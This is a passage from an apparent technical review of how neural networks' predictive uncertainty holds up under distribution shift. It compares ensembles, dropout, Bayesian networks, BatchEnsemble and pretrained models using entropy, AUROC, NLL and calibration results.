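Louizos and Welling repeated the letter test in 2017 but plotted empirical CDFs, which they considered more informative. A CDF needs no bins, and the curves for several models fit on one plot without hiding each other. On unseen classes they prefer curves close to the bottom right corner, because such a curve means confident predictions are rare.

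"Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks" compared six versions of LeNet. All six had error rates between 0.5% and 0.9% on digits, but their entropy curves on letters differed widely. The ordinary network had a median entropy of almost zero, so it assigned about half of the letters to a digit with near certainty. Dropout was in the middle. The paper's own method, which allows more flexible distributions over the weights than independent Gaussians, made the fewest confident predictions.

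One of the Bayesian networks was also overconfident. Its prior, the distribution assumed for the weights before training, favours weights of zero, and Louizos and Welling could remove more than 93% of the weights in each fully connected layer. They suspect that too little randomness remained for the sampled networks to give different predictions for the same letter.

The earlier advantage of ensembles over dropout did not recur with LeNet. Louizos and Welling suggest that ensembles need more tuning on this network, for example in the number of members. Another possible reason is the dropout rate, which was 0.1 in the earlier paper and 0.5 in theirs. They point out that a unit that stays on with probability $\pi$ has variance $\pi(1-\pi)$. This is 0.25 at a dropout rate of 0.5 and 0.09 at a rate of 0.1. Higher variance tends to produce more disagreement and higher entropy.

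The change of architecture cannot be the whole explanation. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Compound Density Networks* (Kristiadi, Däubener and Fischer, 2019) used a fully connected network with one hidden layer, and dropout again did better on letters than a deep ensemble, with an average confidence of 66.5% compared with 74.0%.

Louizos and Welling's second experiment hid five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes during training. The ordinary network was again the most confident on the hidden classes. The entropy curves alone were not enough to compare the other models, because some with similar curves had different error rates on test images from the trained classes. The ensemble and dropout had similar curves, but their error rates were 21% and 16%. The Bayesian networks also had similar curves to one another, but the error rate was 16% for the flexible version and 22% and 23% for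 the simpler ones.

They also plotted entropy and accuracy on labelled images as they made adversarial changes, which are small pixel changes chosen to increase a network's loss. On MNIST, dropout kept more of its accuracy, but its average confidence stayed above 70%. The flexible Bayesian network's accuracy fell almost immediately to near chance, while its entropy rose almost to the maximum. On the five CIFAR-10 classes, every method they tested remained overconfident.

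### Why networks stay confident far from the training data

Most modern image networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning it divides the input space into finitely many regions and the logits are linear functions of the input within each region. An input that moves away from the training data in a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves. There, the gap between the two largest logits grows linearly with distance, unless both logits grow at the same rate.

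Suppose there are two classes and the gap is 2 at some point in this last region, which gives a confidence of 88%. If the gap grows in proportion to the distance, it is 6 at three times the distance and 10 at five times, which gives confidences of 99.8% and 99.995%. The entropy falls towards zero as the input becomes less like anything in the training data. Meronen and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf on this problem.

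Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig proposed a Bayesian remedy in 2020 that treats the weights as uncertain. The logit gap is then uncertain too, and its spread also grows with distance from the data. Suppose the gap is normally distributed with a standard deviation equal to its mean. About 84% of the sampled networks then have a positive gap and 16% a negative one. Far from the data, each sampled network gives one class a probability near 100%, but the networks don't all favor the same class, so the average probability approaches 84% instead of 100%.

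The limit depends on how uncertain the weights are. When their standard deviation is half their mean, the limit is about 98%, which most users would still consider very confident. Averaging over weights prevents complete certainty on very distant inputs, but it doesn't guarantee equal probabilities.

This argument applies to inputs that move arbitrarily far from the training data, but pixel values have a fixed range, so we can't use it to predict the entropy of a particular letter or house number. Meronen and colleagues trained several Bayesian networks on CIFAR-10, and all of them, including one with ReLU units, had somewhat higher entropy on images from CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Entropy rose more on SVHN, whose house numbers look less like the training photographs.

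### Comparing familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A model that is unsure of everything has an ideal entropy curve on unfamiliar inputs such as letters. In *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks*, Huix, Durmus and colleagues (2022) describe how training can push a model towards this state. Variational inference balances fitting the data against keeping the weights close to their prior. When they gave the prior a large influence, accuracy fell and NLL rose, but ECE was low because confidence had fallen along with accuracy.

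They also prove that, for networks with one hidden layer and the standard balance between the two goals, the learned distribution approaches the prior as the layer becomes wider. In their setup, with a prior centred on zero, the units' contributions then cancel out and the logits approach zero. Such a network would give every class nearly the same probability, whether the input is a clear digit or a letter.

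For this reason, an entropy curve for unfamiliar inputs should be plotted beside the curve for familiar ones. Kristiadi and colleagues plot both, and look for a curve near the top left on familiar digits and near the bottom right on unfamiliar letters. The comparison exposed a weakness in a prior network, which had also trained on pictures of clothing as examples of unfamiliar inputs. It had very high entropy on letters, but its accuracy and confidence on digits were lower than those of all the other models tested.

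The two curves also show how well entropy can detect unfamiliar inputs. A system that flags every input with entropy above $h$ detects a share $1 - F_{\text{letters}}(h)$ of the letters and raises false alarms on a share $1 - F_{\text{digits}}(h)$ of the digits. The ROC curve plots the first share against the second for every threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a random letter has higher entropy than a random digit, with ties counting half.

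AUROC depends only on the order of the entropies, not on their level. A model with an entropy of 2.303 on every input has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than guessing, although its curve on letters is ideal. A model with an entropy of 0.01 on every digit and 0.05 on every letter has a perfect AUROC of 1, but it classifies each letter as a digit with more than 99% confidence. Its developer could separate digits from letters with an entropy threshold of 0.03, but a postal machine with a fixed 90% confidence threshold would accept every letter as a digit.

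Kristiadi and colleagues report the AUROC and the average confidence on digits and letters. The table shows four of the models they evaluate. In their compound density network, one network generates a distribution over another network's weights for each input. The normalizing flows model uses Louizos and Welling's method.

| Model | Confidence on digits | Confidence on letters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
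| Compound density network | 97.8% | 43.0% | 0.993 |
| Normalizing flows | 95.9% | 50.4% | 0.977 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 95.0% | 66.5% | 0.928 |
| Deep ensemble | 97.0% | 74.0% | 0.862 |

A model with lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs does not always have a higher AUROC, although it does in every comparison on letters here. *Implicit Variational Inference for High-Dimensional Posteriors* (Uppal, Boomsma and colleagues, 2023) reports results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over three unfamiliar datasets. A Laplace approximation of the last layer had an average confidence of 53.6% on these datasets, compared with 67.2% for a deep ensemble. Its AUROC was slightly lower, at 89.0% against 89.6%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs.

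Ovadia and colleagues found that, among networks trained on CIFAR-10, those with temperature scaling had the highest entropy on SVHN. A temperature above 1 leaves the predicted class unchanged but raises the entropy of every prediction whose probabilities are not already all equal. It therefore shifts the entropy curves to the right for both familiar and unfamiliar images, so the higher entropy on SVHN is not evidence that the network has become better at recognising unfamiliar images.

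With two classes, changing the temperature leaves the order of the entropies unchanged, so the AUROC stays the same. With more classes, the order can change. Suppose a ten-class model gives one image a confidence of 90%, with the rest spread evenly over the other nine classes, and splits its probability for a second image equally between two classes. The entropies are 0.545 and 0.693. At a temperature of 2, the first image's confidence falls to 50% and its entropy rises to 1.792. The second image's entropy barely changes if the other eight logits are far below the top two, so the first image now has the higher entropy.

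### Ambiguous inputs and disagreement between networks

High entropy can also be the right response to a familiar input. If smudged digits of a certain shape are 1s half the time and 7s the other half, the best forecast has an entropy of 0.693. Meronen and colleagues give this as a reason not to rely on entropy alone to detect unfamiliar images, since predictions for hard-to-classify images should have high entropy whether or not the images are familiar.

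For an ensemble, it is possible to separate the uncertainty within each network from the disagreement between them. If $\bar p$ is the average of the distributions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ from $M$ networks, then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I$$

The first term is the mean entropy of the individual networks, often called aleatoric uncertainty and read as ambiguity in the data. The second, $I$, is the mutual information between the class and the choice of network, which is zero if all the networks give the same distribution. Researchers often call $I$ epistemic uncertainty and read it as a lack of knowledge that more training data could reduce. The table shows four cases with three networks and ten classes, with any leftover probability spread evenly.

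| Predictions of the three networks | Entropy of the average | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5 and 7, each with 99% confidence | 1.151 | 0.078 | 1.073 |
| All give one third each to 1, 5 and 7 | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0 |
| All give 7 a probability of 99% | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0 |
| All give every digit 10% | 2.303 | 2.303 | 0 |

The first two cases have almost the same predictive entropy, and the split correctly distinguishes disagreement from shared uncertainty. In the third case, all three networks may be confidently wrong about a letter, and neither term shows this. In the last case, every network gives equal probabilities, which is supposed to be the ideal answer for a letter, but the split attributes all of the entropy to ambiguity in the data.

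Mutual information cannot exceed $\ln M$, so disagreement can add at most $\ln M$ to an ensemble's entropy. If five networks each predict a digit with 99% confidence, the entropy of their averaged prediction is at most $0.078 + \ln 5 = 1.687$, well below the ten-class maximum of 2.303. The number of networks or samples can therefore affect a comparison of entropy curves, especially when each network is very confident.

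Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, measured both terms under shift. BatchEnsemble uses less compute and memory than a standard ensemble because its members share most of their weights. The researchers created the shift by moving records with extreme values of two important features from the training data to the test set. By their formula, such records make up about half of the shifted test set, so its averages mix ordinary and unusual cases.

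The clearest result came from predicting house prices in California, a regression task where the corresponding split applies to the variance of the prediction. In a deep ensemble, the disagreement term rose from 0.001 to 0.386 under shift and accounted for almost all of the increase in variance. But the term for noise in the data also tripled, from 0.010 to 0.031. Prices may be harder to predict in unusual districts, or the networks may estimate the noise badly there. The true noise was unknown, so the experiment could not show which explanation was right.

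The results were less consistent on classification tasks, where Blørstad and colleagues used the entropy formula. Disagreement changed little on census and breast cancer records but rose substantially on the task of telling nasal from oral vowels. The deep ensemble showed the most disagreement on shifted census data, while dropout showed the most on shifted vowels.

Meronen and colleagues measured how much the predicted probabilities varied between sampled networks, and they consider this variance better than entropy for detecting unfamiliar images. For their ReLU network, however, the variance was higher on CIFAR-100 than on SVHN, whose images are much less similar to the training images. Entropy was higher on SVHN, as expected. Disagreement between sampled networks is therefore useful evidence that an input is unfamiliar, but it is unsafe to treat the two terms as pure measures of ignorance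 and ambiguity.

### Are equal probabilities the right answer?

The preference for the bottom right corner assumes that an ideal model gives all known classes equal probability when an input comes from an unseen class. One objection is that an ordinary softmax classifier is trained only to identify which digit an image shows, assuming it shows one. For a plain vertical stroke, the best answer is then probably 1. A network that gave all ten digits equal probability would better signal that the stroke might be a letter, but it would be worse at recognising the stroke if it were a 1.

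Equal probabilities are also a poor forecast when the classes are not equally common. On the Criteo advertisements, a model with no information about a record should predict the overall click rate of about 25%, but rewarding higher entropy would push its prediction toward 50%.

Some tests apply the same ideal of equal probabilities to inputs that still have a correct label. Kristiadi and colleagues trained networks on pictures of clothing and treated upside-down pictures of clothing as unfamiliar. This is a covariate shift, because an upside-down shirt is still a shirt. A network that classifies most of the flipped pictures correctly would be severely underconfident if it gave every class equal probability. Because labels are available, NLL and ECE are better measures here than distance from the bottom right corner.

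Many applications do not need equal probabilities either. The postal machine sends a letter to a clerk whether the network's confidence is 10% or 60%. So for such a system, the left part of the curve, which shows how many unfamiliar inputs receive confident answers, matters more than how close the rest comes to $\ln K$.

### Monitoring without labels

Computing entropy doesn't require labels, so developers can also use it to monitor a model after release. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) subtract the model's mean entropy on a reference set, collected under normal conditions, from its mean entropy on recent inputs. A large difference suggests that the inputs have changed.

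Comparing mean entropies can miss important changes. Models C and D differ by only 0.01 in mean entropy, but comparing their full entropy distributions would show how they differ. Even the full distribution may not reveal a shift if a network confidently assigns the new inputs to classes it was trained on, as ordinary networks often do with rotated digits and letters. High entropy can also cause false alarms when more of the inputs are ambiguous but the model is still well calibrated.

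Lamaakal and colleagues therefore combine entropy with other signals, including a test of whether the network's internal representations have changed. They also request correct labels for a small random sample of recent inputs to calculate an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound exceeds a chosen limit, the system stops answering on its own and hands cases over, for example to a person. The sample must be random for the bound to hold. Checking only the inputs with the highest entropy would miss confident errors, which have low entropy.

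## Results for ensembles, dropout and Bayesian neural networks

The most influential comparison of these methods under shift is the 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still cites it as the standard demonstration that the performance of ensembles degrades most slowly as shift grows. Later studies also find that an ensemble does better than one network of the same design. Researchers disagree about why, and about whether a larger single network would do as well.

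### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues compared seven methods: a plain network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble of ten networks, variational inference, and two variants that reduce computation by applying dropout or variational inference only to the last layer. They left out methods with a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs because some of these train on such inputs, which would have given them an unfair advantage.

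They trained LeNet on MNIST digits, a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. For newsgroup posts, they used a small LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, and for the Criteo advertisements they used a network with three hidden layers. They tuned each method's settings automatically on clean held-out data, except on ImageNet. Dropout and variational inference averaged 128 random predictions for each photograph.

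The table gives results for 80 corrupted versions of each photograph test set, one for each of 16 corruption types at five severities. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of the corrupted sets exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10: median NLL | CIFAR-10: median ECE | CIFAR-10: upper-quartile ECE | ImageNet: median NLL | ImageNet: upper-quartile ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.120 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 2.912 | 0.164 |
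| Temperature scaling | 0.871 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 2.837 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.771 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 3.046 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.653 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 2.446 | 0.053 |
| Variational inference | 0.823 | 0.064 | 0.187 | not tested | not tested |
| Last-layer dropout | 1.086 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 2.858 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 1.158 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 3.504 | 0.148 |

The published CIFAR-10 table has the labels of the upper and lower NLL quartiles the wrong way round, which does not affect the medians.

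Accuracy and calibration worsened with increasing shift for every method. The ensemble had the lowest median NLL on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and its lead in ECE was largest on the harder corruptions. On CIFAR-10, its median ECE was about the same as dropout's, but its upper quartile was 0.110, compared with 0.174 for dropout. Methods that were well calibrated on clean images were not always well calibrated on corrupted ones, and temperature scaling was the clearest example. Dropout ranked second on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it had a worse NLL than the plain network despite a better ECE.

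On the newsgroup posts, only the ensemble's predictions had consistently higher entropy for held-out topics than for topics seen in training. The ensemble also did best on the DNA sequences, but when the test included unseen bacteria, fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

On the Criteo advertisements, the median NLL was 0.788 for the plain network, 0.577 for dropout and 0.552 for the ensemble, although dropout had the lowest ECE. A constant forecast of the click rate has an NLL of 0.562, so at the median level of corruption the ensemble did only slightly better than this baseline, and the plain network did much worse.

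Variational inference failed on this task. Its NLL was 7.479 and its ECE was 0.254 at the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile. A network that predicts "no click" with near certainty for every record would have an ECE equal to the share of clicked advertisements, about a quarter. Training therefore seems to have collapsed to a constant answer, and a sweep of this network gives a flat curve only because the network ignores its input.

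### A different winner on rotated digits

Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits, but it had the best Brier score by a wide margin under strong rotation or translation. The methods' accuracy curves were hard to tell apart, so most of its advantage came from lower confidence.

Low confidence improves NLL on heavily rotated digits because almost every network misclassifies most of them. Suppose one model always has 98% confidence and another always has 60%, and both spread the remaining probability and their errors evenly over the other nine digits. At 98% accuracy, the 60% model has the worse NLL, 0.563 against 0.142. At 20% accuracy, its NLL is far better, 2.593 against 4.891. It would therefore have a much better average NLL over a sweep with many large angles, even though its confidence is the same at every angle. Ovadia and colleagues also found that variational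 inference had high entropy on letters, but so would a model with low confidence on all inputs.

Variational inference was also applied somewhat differently to MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, every layer of the network had uncertain weights. On CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues made only one layer in each ResNet block uncertain, removed a standard normalisation step and had to tune the starting values carefully. They could not get variational inference to work well on ImageNet or with the LSTM. A good result on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a larger network.

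They conclude that the ranking of methods on MNIST does not reflect the ranking on the other datasets. Rotated digits are still useful for checking that the code works and for seeing how confidence changes in a simple case. Ranking methods only by rotated digits would have led to recommending variational inference over ensembles, even though ensembles did better on photographs, text and advertisements.

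### Randomness in the last layer only

Using dropout or variational inference only in the last layer adds little computation because the rest of the network processes each image just once. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, these variants were about as good as the plain network. The tables in Ovadia and colleagues' paper show small differences in both directions on shifted data, except that last-layer variational inference had a clearly higher NLL on ImageNet. Ovadia and colleagues nevertheless describe both variants as worse than the plain network on shifted data.

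A likely reason is that all the sampled last layers receive the same features. If blur makes the earlier layers produce features typical of a frog from a picture of a cat, most of the sampled last layers will predict "frog", and averaging their predictions will not lower the confidence much. Drawing more samples would not help in this case, and it had little effect on the last-layer methods in the benchmark.

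Not every last-layer method has this weakness. *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues, 2021) applied a Laplace approximation to the last layer of networks trained on CIFAR-10. Average confidence on SVHN house numbers fell from 77.5% to 60.5%, slightly below the 62.8% of a deep ensemble. Confidence on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell, from 97.2% to 94.1%, so some of the change was a general drop in confidence. But the method also separated the two kinds of image better, with AUROC rising from 0.917 to 0.936. The deep ensemble reached 0.954, and an ensemble with a Laplace approximation in each member reached 0.962, with an average confidence of 52.3% on SVHN.

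### How many networks an ensemble needs

Ovadia and colleagues tested ensembles of up to 50 networks on blurred images and found that five gave most of the improvement. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) reports that in the original experiments by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, five networks helped considerably and using more than ten added little.

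An ensemble's Brier score equals the average Brier score of its members minus the variance of their predictions. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact. Suppose three networks classify an image of a 1. The first is certain it is a 1, the second that it is a 5, and the third that it is a 7. Their Brier scores are 0, 2 and 2, which average 4/3. The variance of their predictions, summed over the classes, is 2/3. The ensemble gives each of the three digits a probability of 1/3, so its Brier score is 2/3, which equals 4/3 minus 2/3.

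Now let $V$ be the variance among all the networks that the same training procedure could produce from different random starts. Averaging $M$ independent networks reduces this variance to $V/M$, so the expected improvement over one network is

$$V - \frac{V}{M} = V\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)$$

Two networks give 50% of the improvement of an infinitely large ensemble, five give 80%, ten give 90% and 50 give 98%. These shares are the same at every severity, although $V$ is larger where the networks disagree more.

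An ensemble's Brier score and NLL therefore also can't be worse than the average of its members' scores on any test set. This made it partly a mathematical certainty that the ensemble would beat the plain network on these two scores, so the informative result is the size of the gap. There is no such guarantee for ECE. Averaging well-calibrated networks that disagree lowers confidence and tends to raise accuracy, which can make the ensemble underconfident. This may be why dropout had a lower ECE than the ensemble on the easier CIFAR-10 corruptions, with a lower quartile of 0.021 compared with 0.031 for the ensemble.

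### Could one larger network do as well?

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as a single member, so its advantage could come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by doubling the number of filters in each layer of the plain and dropout networks. Under medium and strong corruption, the wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals, which the researchers took as evidence that size did not explain the ensemble's advantage.

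The test was limited because the wide network was still less than half as large as the ensemble. Doubling the filters only roughly quadruples the number of weights, since each layer then has twice as many inputs and outputs. Widening is also only one way to make a network larger.

Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single wider network, WideResNet-18-4, chosen because it performed about as well on CIFAR-10, not because it was the same size. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, accuracy was 94.26% for the ensemble and 94.28% for the single network. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for the same classes, the accuracies were 86.10% and 86.26%. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on the original test set and 0.210 on the new one. Ensembling and widening also helped on largely the same images. Their improvements over one ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81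 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one.

Abe and colleagues also questioned the usual explanation for why ensembles become less confident on unfamiliar images, which is that the members disagree more there. In their experiments, members did disagree more on CINIC-10 than on CIFAR-10, which has the same classes but none of the ImageNet images that make up part of CINIC-10. However, the individual networks were also less certain on CINIC-10. Among images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, disagreement was nearly the same in both datasets, so it added little information about whether an image was unfamiliar beyond the individual networks' uncertainty.

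This result is less certain for corrupted images. On heavy Gaussian noise, for example, the members of an ensemble of one architecture disagreed considerably more than expected from their individual uncertainty. Abe and colleagues give more weight to collected photographs, where their results were more consistent, but the 2019 benchmark consists of synthetic corruptions.

The study's broadest test covered hundreds of single networks and ensembles. For single networks, performance on clean data largely predicted performance on shifted data. Ensembles did no better on shifted data, in accuracy, NLL or Brier score, than single networks that matched them on clean data. This is evidence against the idea that disagreement among an ensemble's members makes it more robust. Under the heaviest corruptions, the relation between clean and shifted performance weakened, but the results of ensembles and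 single networks still overlapped heavily.

The evidence on calibration is weaker. Even for single networks, ECE on clean data hardly predicted ECE on shifted data. This agrees with the 2019 benchmark but rules out this kind of comparison, so Abe and colleagues rely on a version of ECE that takes the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy. From ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, a straight line explained only 11% of the variation in this measure, so the finding that ensembles follow the same trend as single networks means little there. On CIFAR-10.1, ensembles did have a somewhat better standard ECE than single networks with the same clean ECE.

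The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. One found that a network with twice the filters did not match an ensemble of ten ResNet-20s on corrupted images, while the other found that a carefully chosen wide network matched an ensemble of four ResNet-18s on newly collected images. To settle the question for corrupted images, someone would have to match a single network to an ensemble on clean data and then test both at every corruption severity. The result is hard to predict because Guo and colleagues found that larger networks can be more accurate yet more overconfident.

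Abe and colleagues still regard ensembling as a dependable way to improve a network, because finding a single network that does equally well can be hard. The choice then depends on how much computation each option requires. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* recommends comparing methods that use the same amount of computation, because much of the apparent advantage of ensembles comes from training several networks.

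### Why accurate Bayesian averaging can fail

Ovadia and colleagues attributed the success of ensembles and dropout to averaging over several plausible networks. If that is right, a more accurate Bayesian average should do even better. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which draws sets of weights from the posterior, the distribution of weights that remain plausible after training. HMC is far too slow for ordinary use. Collecting 720 sets of weights for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 took 512 specialised processors and as much computation as 60 million passes through the training data.

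On clean images, the HMC average had better accuracy and log-likelihood than an ensemble of 50 networks. On the 16 corruption types from the 2019 benchmark, it was the worst of the methods compared, and a single ordinary network did better under strong corruption.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explain the failure with the black pixels at the edge of MNIST images. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Some corner pixels are zero in every training image, so their weights are always multiplied by zero and have no effect on any training prediction. The training data therefore contain no information about these weights. By Bayes' rule,

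$$p(w \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\text{data} \mid w)\, p(w)$$

and since the first factor is the same for every value of such a weight, its posterior equals its prior. Each network drawn from the posterior then has random weights on the corner pixels, usually from a bell curve around zero.

These random weights affect the output only when fog or noise makes the corner pixels brighter. Suppose 64 pixels were always black in training, their weights have a standard deviation of 0.25, and fog raises each pixel to 0.5. The input to each first-layer unit then shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of $0.25 \times 0.5 \times \sqrt{64} = 1$. The shift differs from unit to unit and affects the later layers, where it can change the prediction.

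Ordinary training avoids this because it usually includes a penalty on large weights. A corner pixel's weight doesn't affect the fit to the training data, so the penalty shrinks it to zero and the pixel has no effect on the network's predictions. A deep ensemble averages several networks trained this way, so the pixel doesn't affect its predictions either. Izmailov and colleagues argue that dropout and other common approximations are also close enough to ordinary training to avoid most of the problem.

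Photographs have few pixels that are always black, but the argument applies to any combination of pixels that stays constant in training. For a convolutional network, which scans an image in small patches, the relevant combinations are those within a patch. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so the combinations that measure fine alternations of light and dark stay close to zero in training, but noise adds such alternations.

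To test the explanation, Izmailov and colleagues added noise to MNIST digits along particular directions (combinations of pixels). When the noise was along the 50 directions in which the training data vary least, the accuracy of the HMC average fell greatly, but that of the ordinary network hardly changed. When it was along the 50 directions in which the data vary most, the two were about equally robust. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the two kinds of noise differ only in direction.

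Bayesian neural networks can lose much more accuracy under distribution shift than ordinary networks or deep ensembles. At the highest severity of pixelation on CIFAR-10, the HMC average of the ResNet-20 classified 44% of images correctly, compared with 69% for the ordinary network, although the HMC average was over five percentage points more accurate on clean images. On foggy or brightened digits, one of the Bayesian convolutional networks was no better than random guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

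Rotation and translation did much less harm. A slightly tilted digit still has black corners, so the random weights still have no effect. A test on rotated digits would not have revealed the failure, which is another reason not to judge a method by that test alone.

As a remedy, Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that gives first-layer weights a small variance along directions in which the training images hardly vary, so the sampled networks largely ignore those directions. This made HMC competitive with deep ensembles on many corruptions, but under changes of contrast on CIFAR-10 it still did worse than one ordinary network. Because HMC needs so much compute, most of these experiments used small networks. The reported results are also for accuracy rather than calibration. In the earlier HMC study, log-likelihood also got worse, so any loss of confidence from disagreement between the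 sampled networks did not make up for the extra errors.

### Cheaper ensembles in 2026

The members of a BatchEnsemble share one table of weights per layer, and each member has two lists of numbers, one to rescale the table's rows and one to rescale its columns. For a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, a BatchEnsemble with four members has 10,000 shared weights plus 200 numbers per member, or 10,800 in total, compared with 40,000 weights for four separate networks.

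Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, used the 2019 protocol to compare BatchEnsemble with other methods. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds, using four members in each ensemble and four random predictions for dropout. The table gives their results at the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, with disagreement measured as mutual information.

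| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 55.8% | 2.545 | 0.323 | 0.327 | none |
| Dropout | 57.8% | 2.054 | 0.251 | 0.449 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 57.5% | 1.682 | 0.206 | 0.593 | 0.176 |
| BatchEnsemble | 54.7% | 2.357 | 0.308 | 0.400 | 0.008 |

The single network, dropout and the deep ensemble rank in the same order on NLL and ECE as in 2019. The deep ensemble was no more accurate than dropout, so its lower NLL came from better probabilities rather than more correct answers. It was still badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.206 here compared with 0.007 on clean images. If the calibration errors are all overconfidence, as is likely at this severity, its average confidence was about 78% at an accuracy of 57.5%. On the same assumption, the single network's average confidence was about 88%. Its NLL was worse than the 2.303 it would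 have scored by giving every class equal probability.

BatchEnsemble behaved much like the single network. Its members hardly disagreed, and Zamyatin and colleagues found that the members' weights were almost identical on MNIST. BatchEnsemble saved memory by using 11.2 million weights instead of the deep ensemble's 44.7 million, but it reduced training time only from 75 minutes to 61 because every member still had to process all the training images.

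Blørstad and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on tabular data and time series, using ensembles of ten small networks. On California house prices scaled from 0 to 1, a shift towards extreme records raised the typical prediction error from about 0.10 to 0.18 for BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble, but to 0.54 for dropout and the single network. On shifted census records, BatchEnsemble had the best NLL, Brier score and ECE of the four methods. It used about 7,600 weights, compared with 46,100 for the deep ensemble.

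The four methods tied on ECE for breast cancer records, but this is not evidence that they are equally well calibrated. The dataset has only 569 records, about a fifth of which were in the test set, and Roelofs and colleagues estimate that a test set this small can reveal only calibration errors of more than about ten percentage points.

Blørstad and colleagues suggest that it is hard to make BatchEnsemble members differ from one another in convolutional networks, which already reuse the same weights across the whole image. They acknowledge that this does not explain the MNIST result, because that network was not convolutional. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute getting worse results than the original BatchEnsemble paper to scale, because that paper used larger networks and trained them for much longer. But the networks for tabular data were very small, so scale cannot be the whole explanation.

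The starting values may also matter. Zamyatin and colleagues drew the members' scaling numbers from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, so about 98% of them were positive and the members began as similar networks. Blørstad and colleagues found no improvement over random signs, which make about half the numbers negative, so the members begin far apart. Neither group tried the other's starting values on its own data, though doing so would be an easy way to test whether the starting values explain the conflict.

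## Results for pretrained models and for temperature scaling

In the 2019 benchmark, Ovadia and colleagues trained each network only on the task they tested. Most image classifiers now start from a large network pretrained on a big, general collection of images. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on images for the task. Pretrained networks tend to be more accurate under shift. It is harder to tell whether their probabilities are also more trustworthy, because some of these networks are underconfident on clean images and a shift can hide that error.

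### Newer architectures in 2021

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that larger, more accurate networks were also more overconfident. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues examined whether this was still true. They compared 180 image classifiers on 79 test sets, made up of ImageNet and shifted versions of it. The classifiers came from 16 families, each a single design in several sizes. The families included AlexNet, pretrained ResNets called BiT, vision transformers (ViT), and MLP-Mixer, which uses only fully connected layers. They fitted temperatures on a fifth of the clean ImageNet validation images and computed all results on the rest.

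ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT were accurate and well calibrated on clean images. On ImageNet-C, ECE generally rose with corruption severity for every family, but more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer, with or without temperature scaling. Within most families, the larger networks had slightly higher ECE on clean images but lower ECE under strong corruption.

The amount of pretraining data didn't explain the differences between model families. When one BiT network was pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, its ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, respectively. Minderer and colleagues therefore suspect that architecture matters, particularly that networks without convolutions have an advantage. But these figures are for clean images, so they don't show why ECE rose more slowly for ViT under corruption.

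They also found that the number of bins determined whether ECE rose or fell as the error rate increased across the BiT networks, because the bias from small bins is larger for less accurate networks. They chose 100 equal-mass bins, which hold about 400 ImageNet images each.

A small advantage in ECE may also matter less than accuracy. They compared two BiT networks for a user who can reject uncertain predictions at a fixed penalty. One network had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, and the other had an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate network gave the user a lower overall penalty unless the user rejected more than about 70% of its predictions.

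### Networks that start out underconfident

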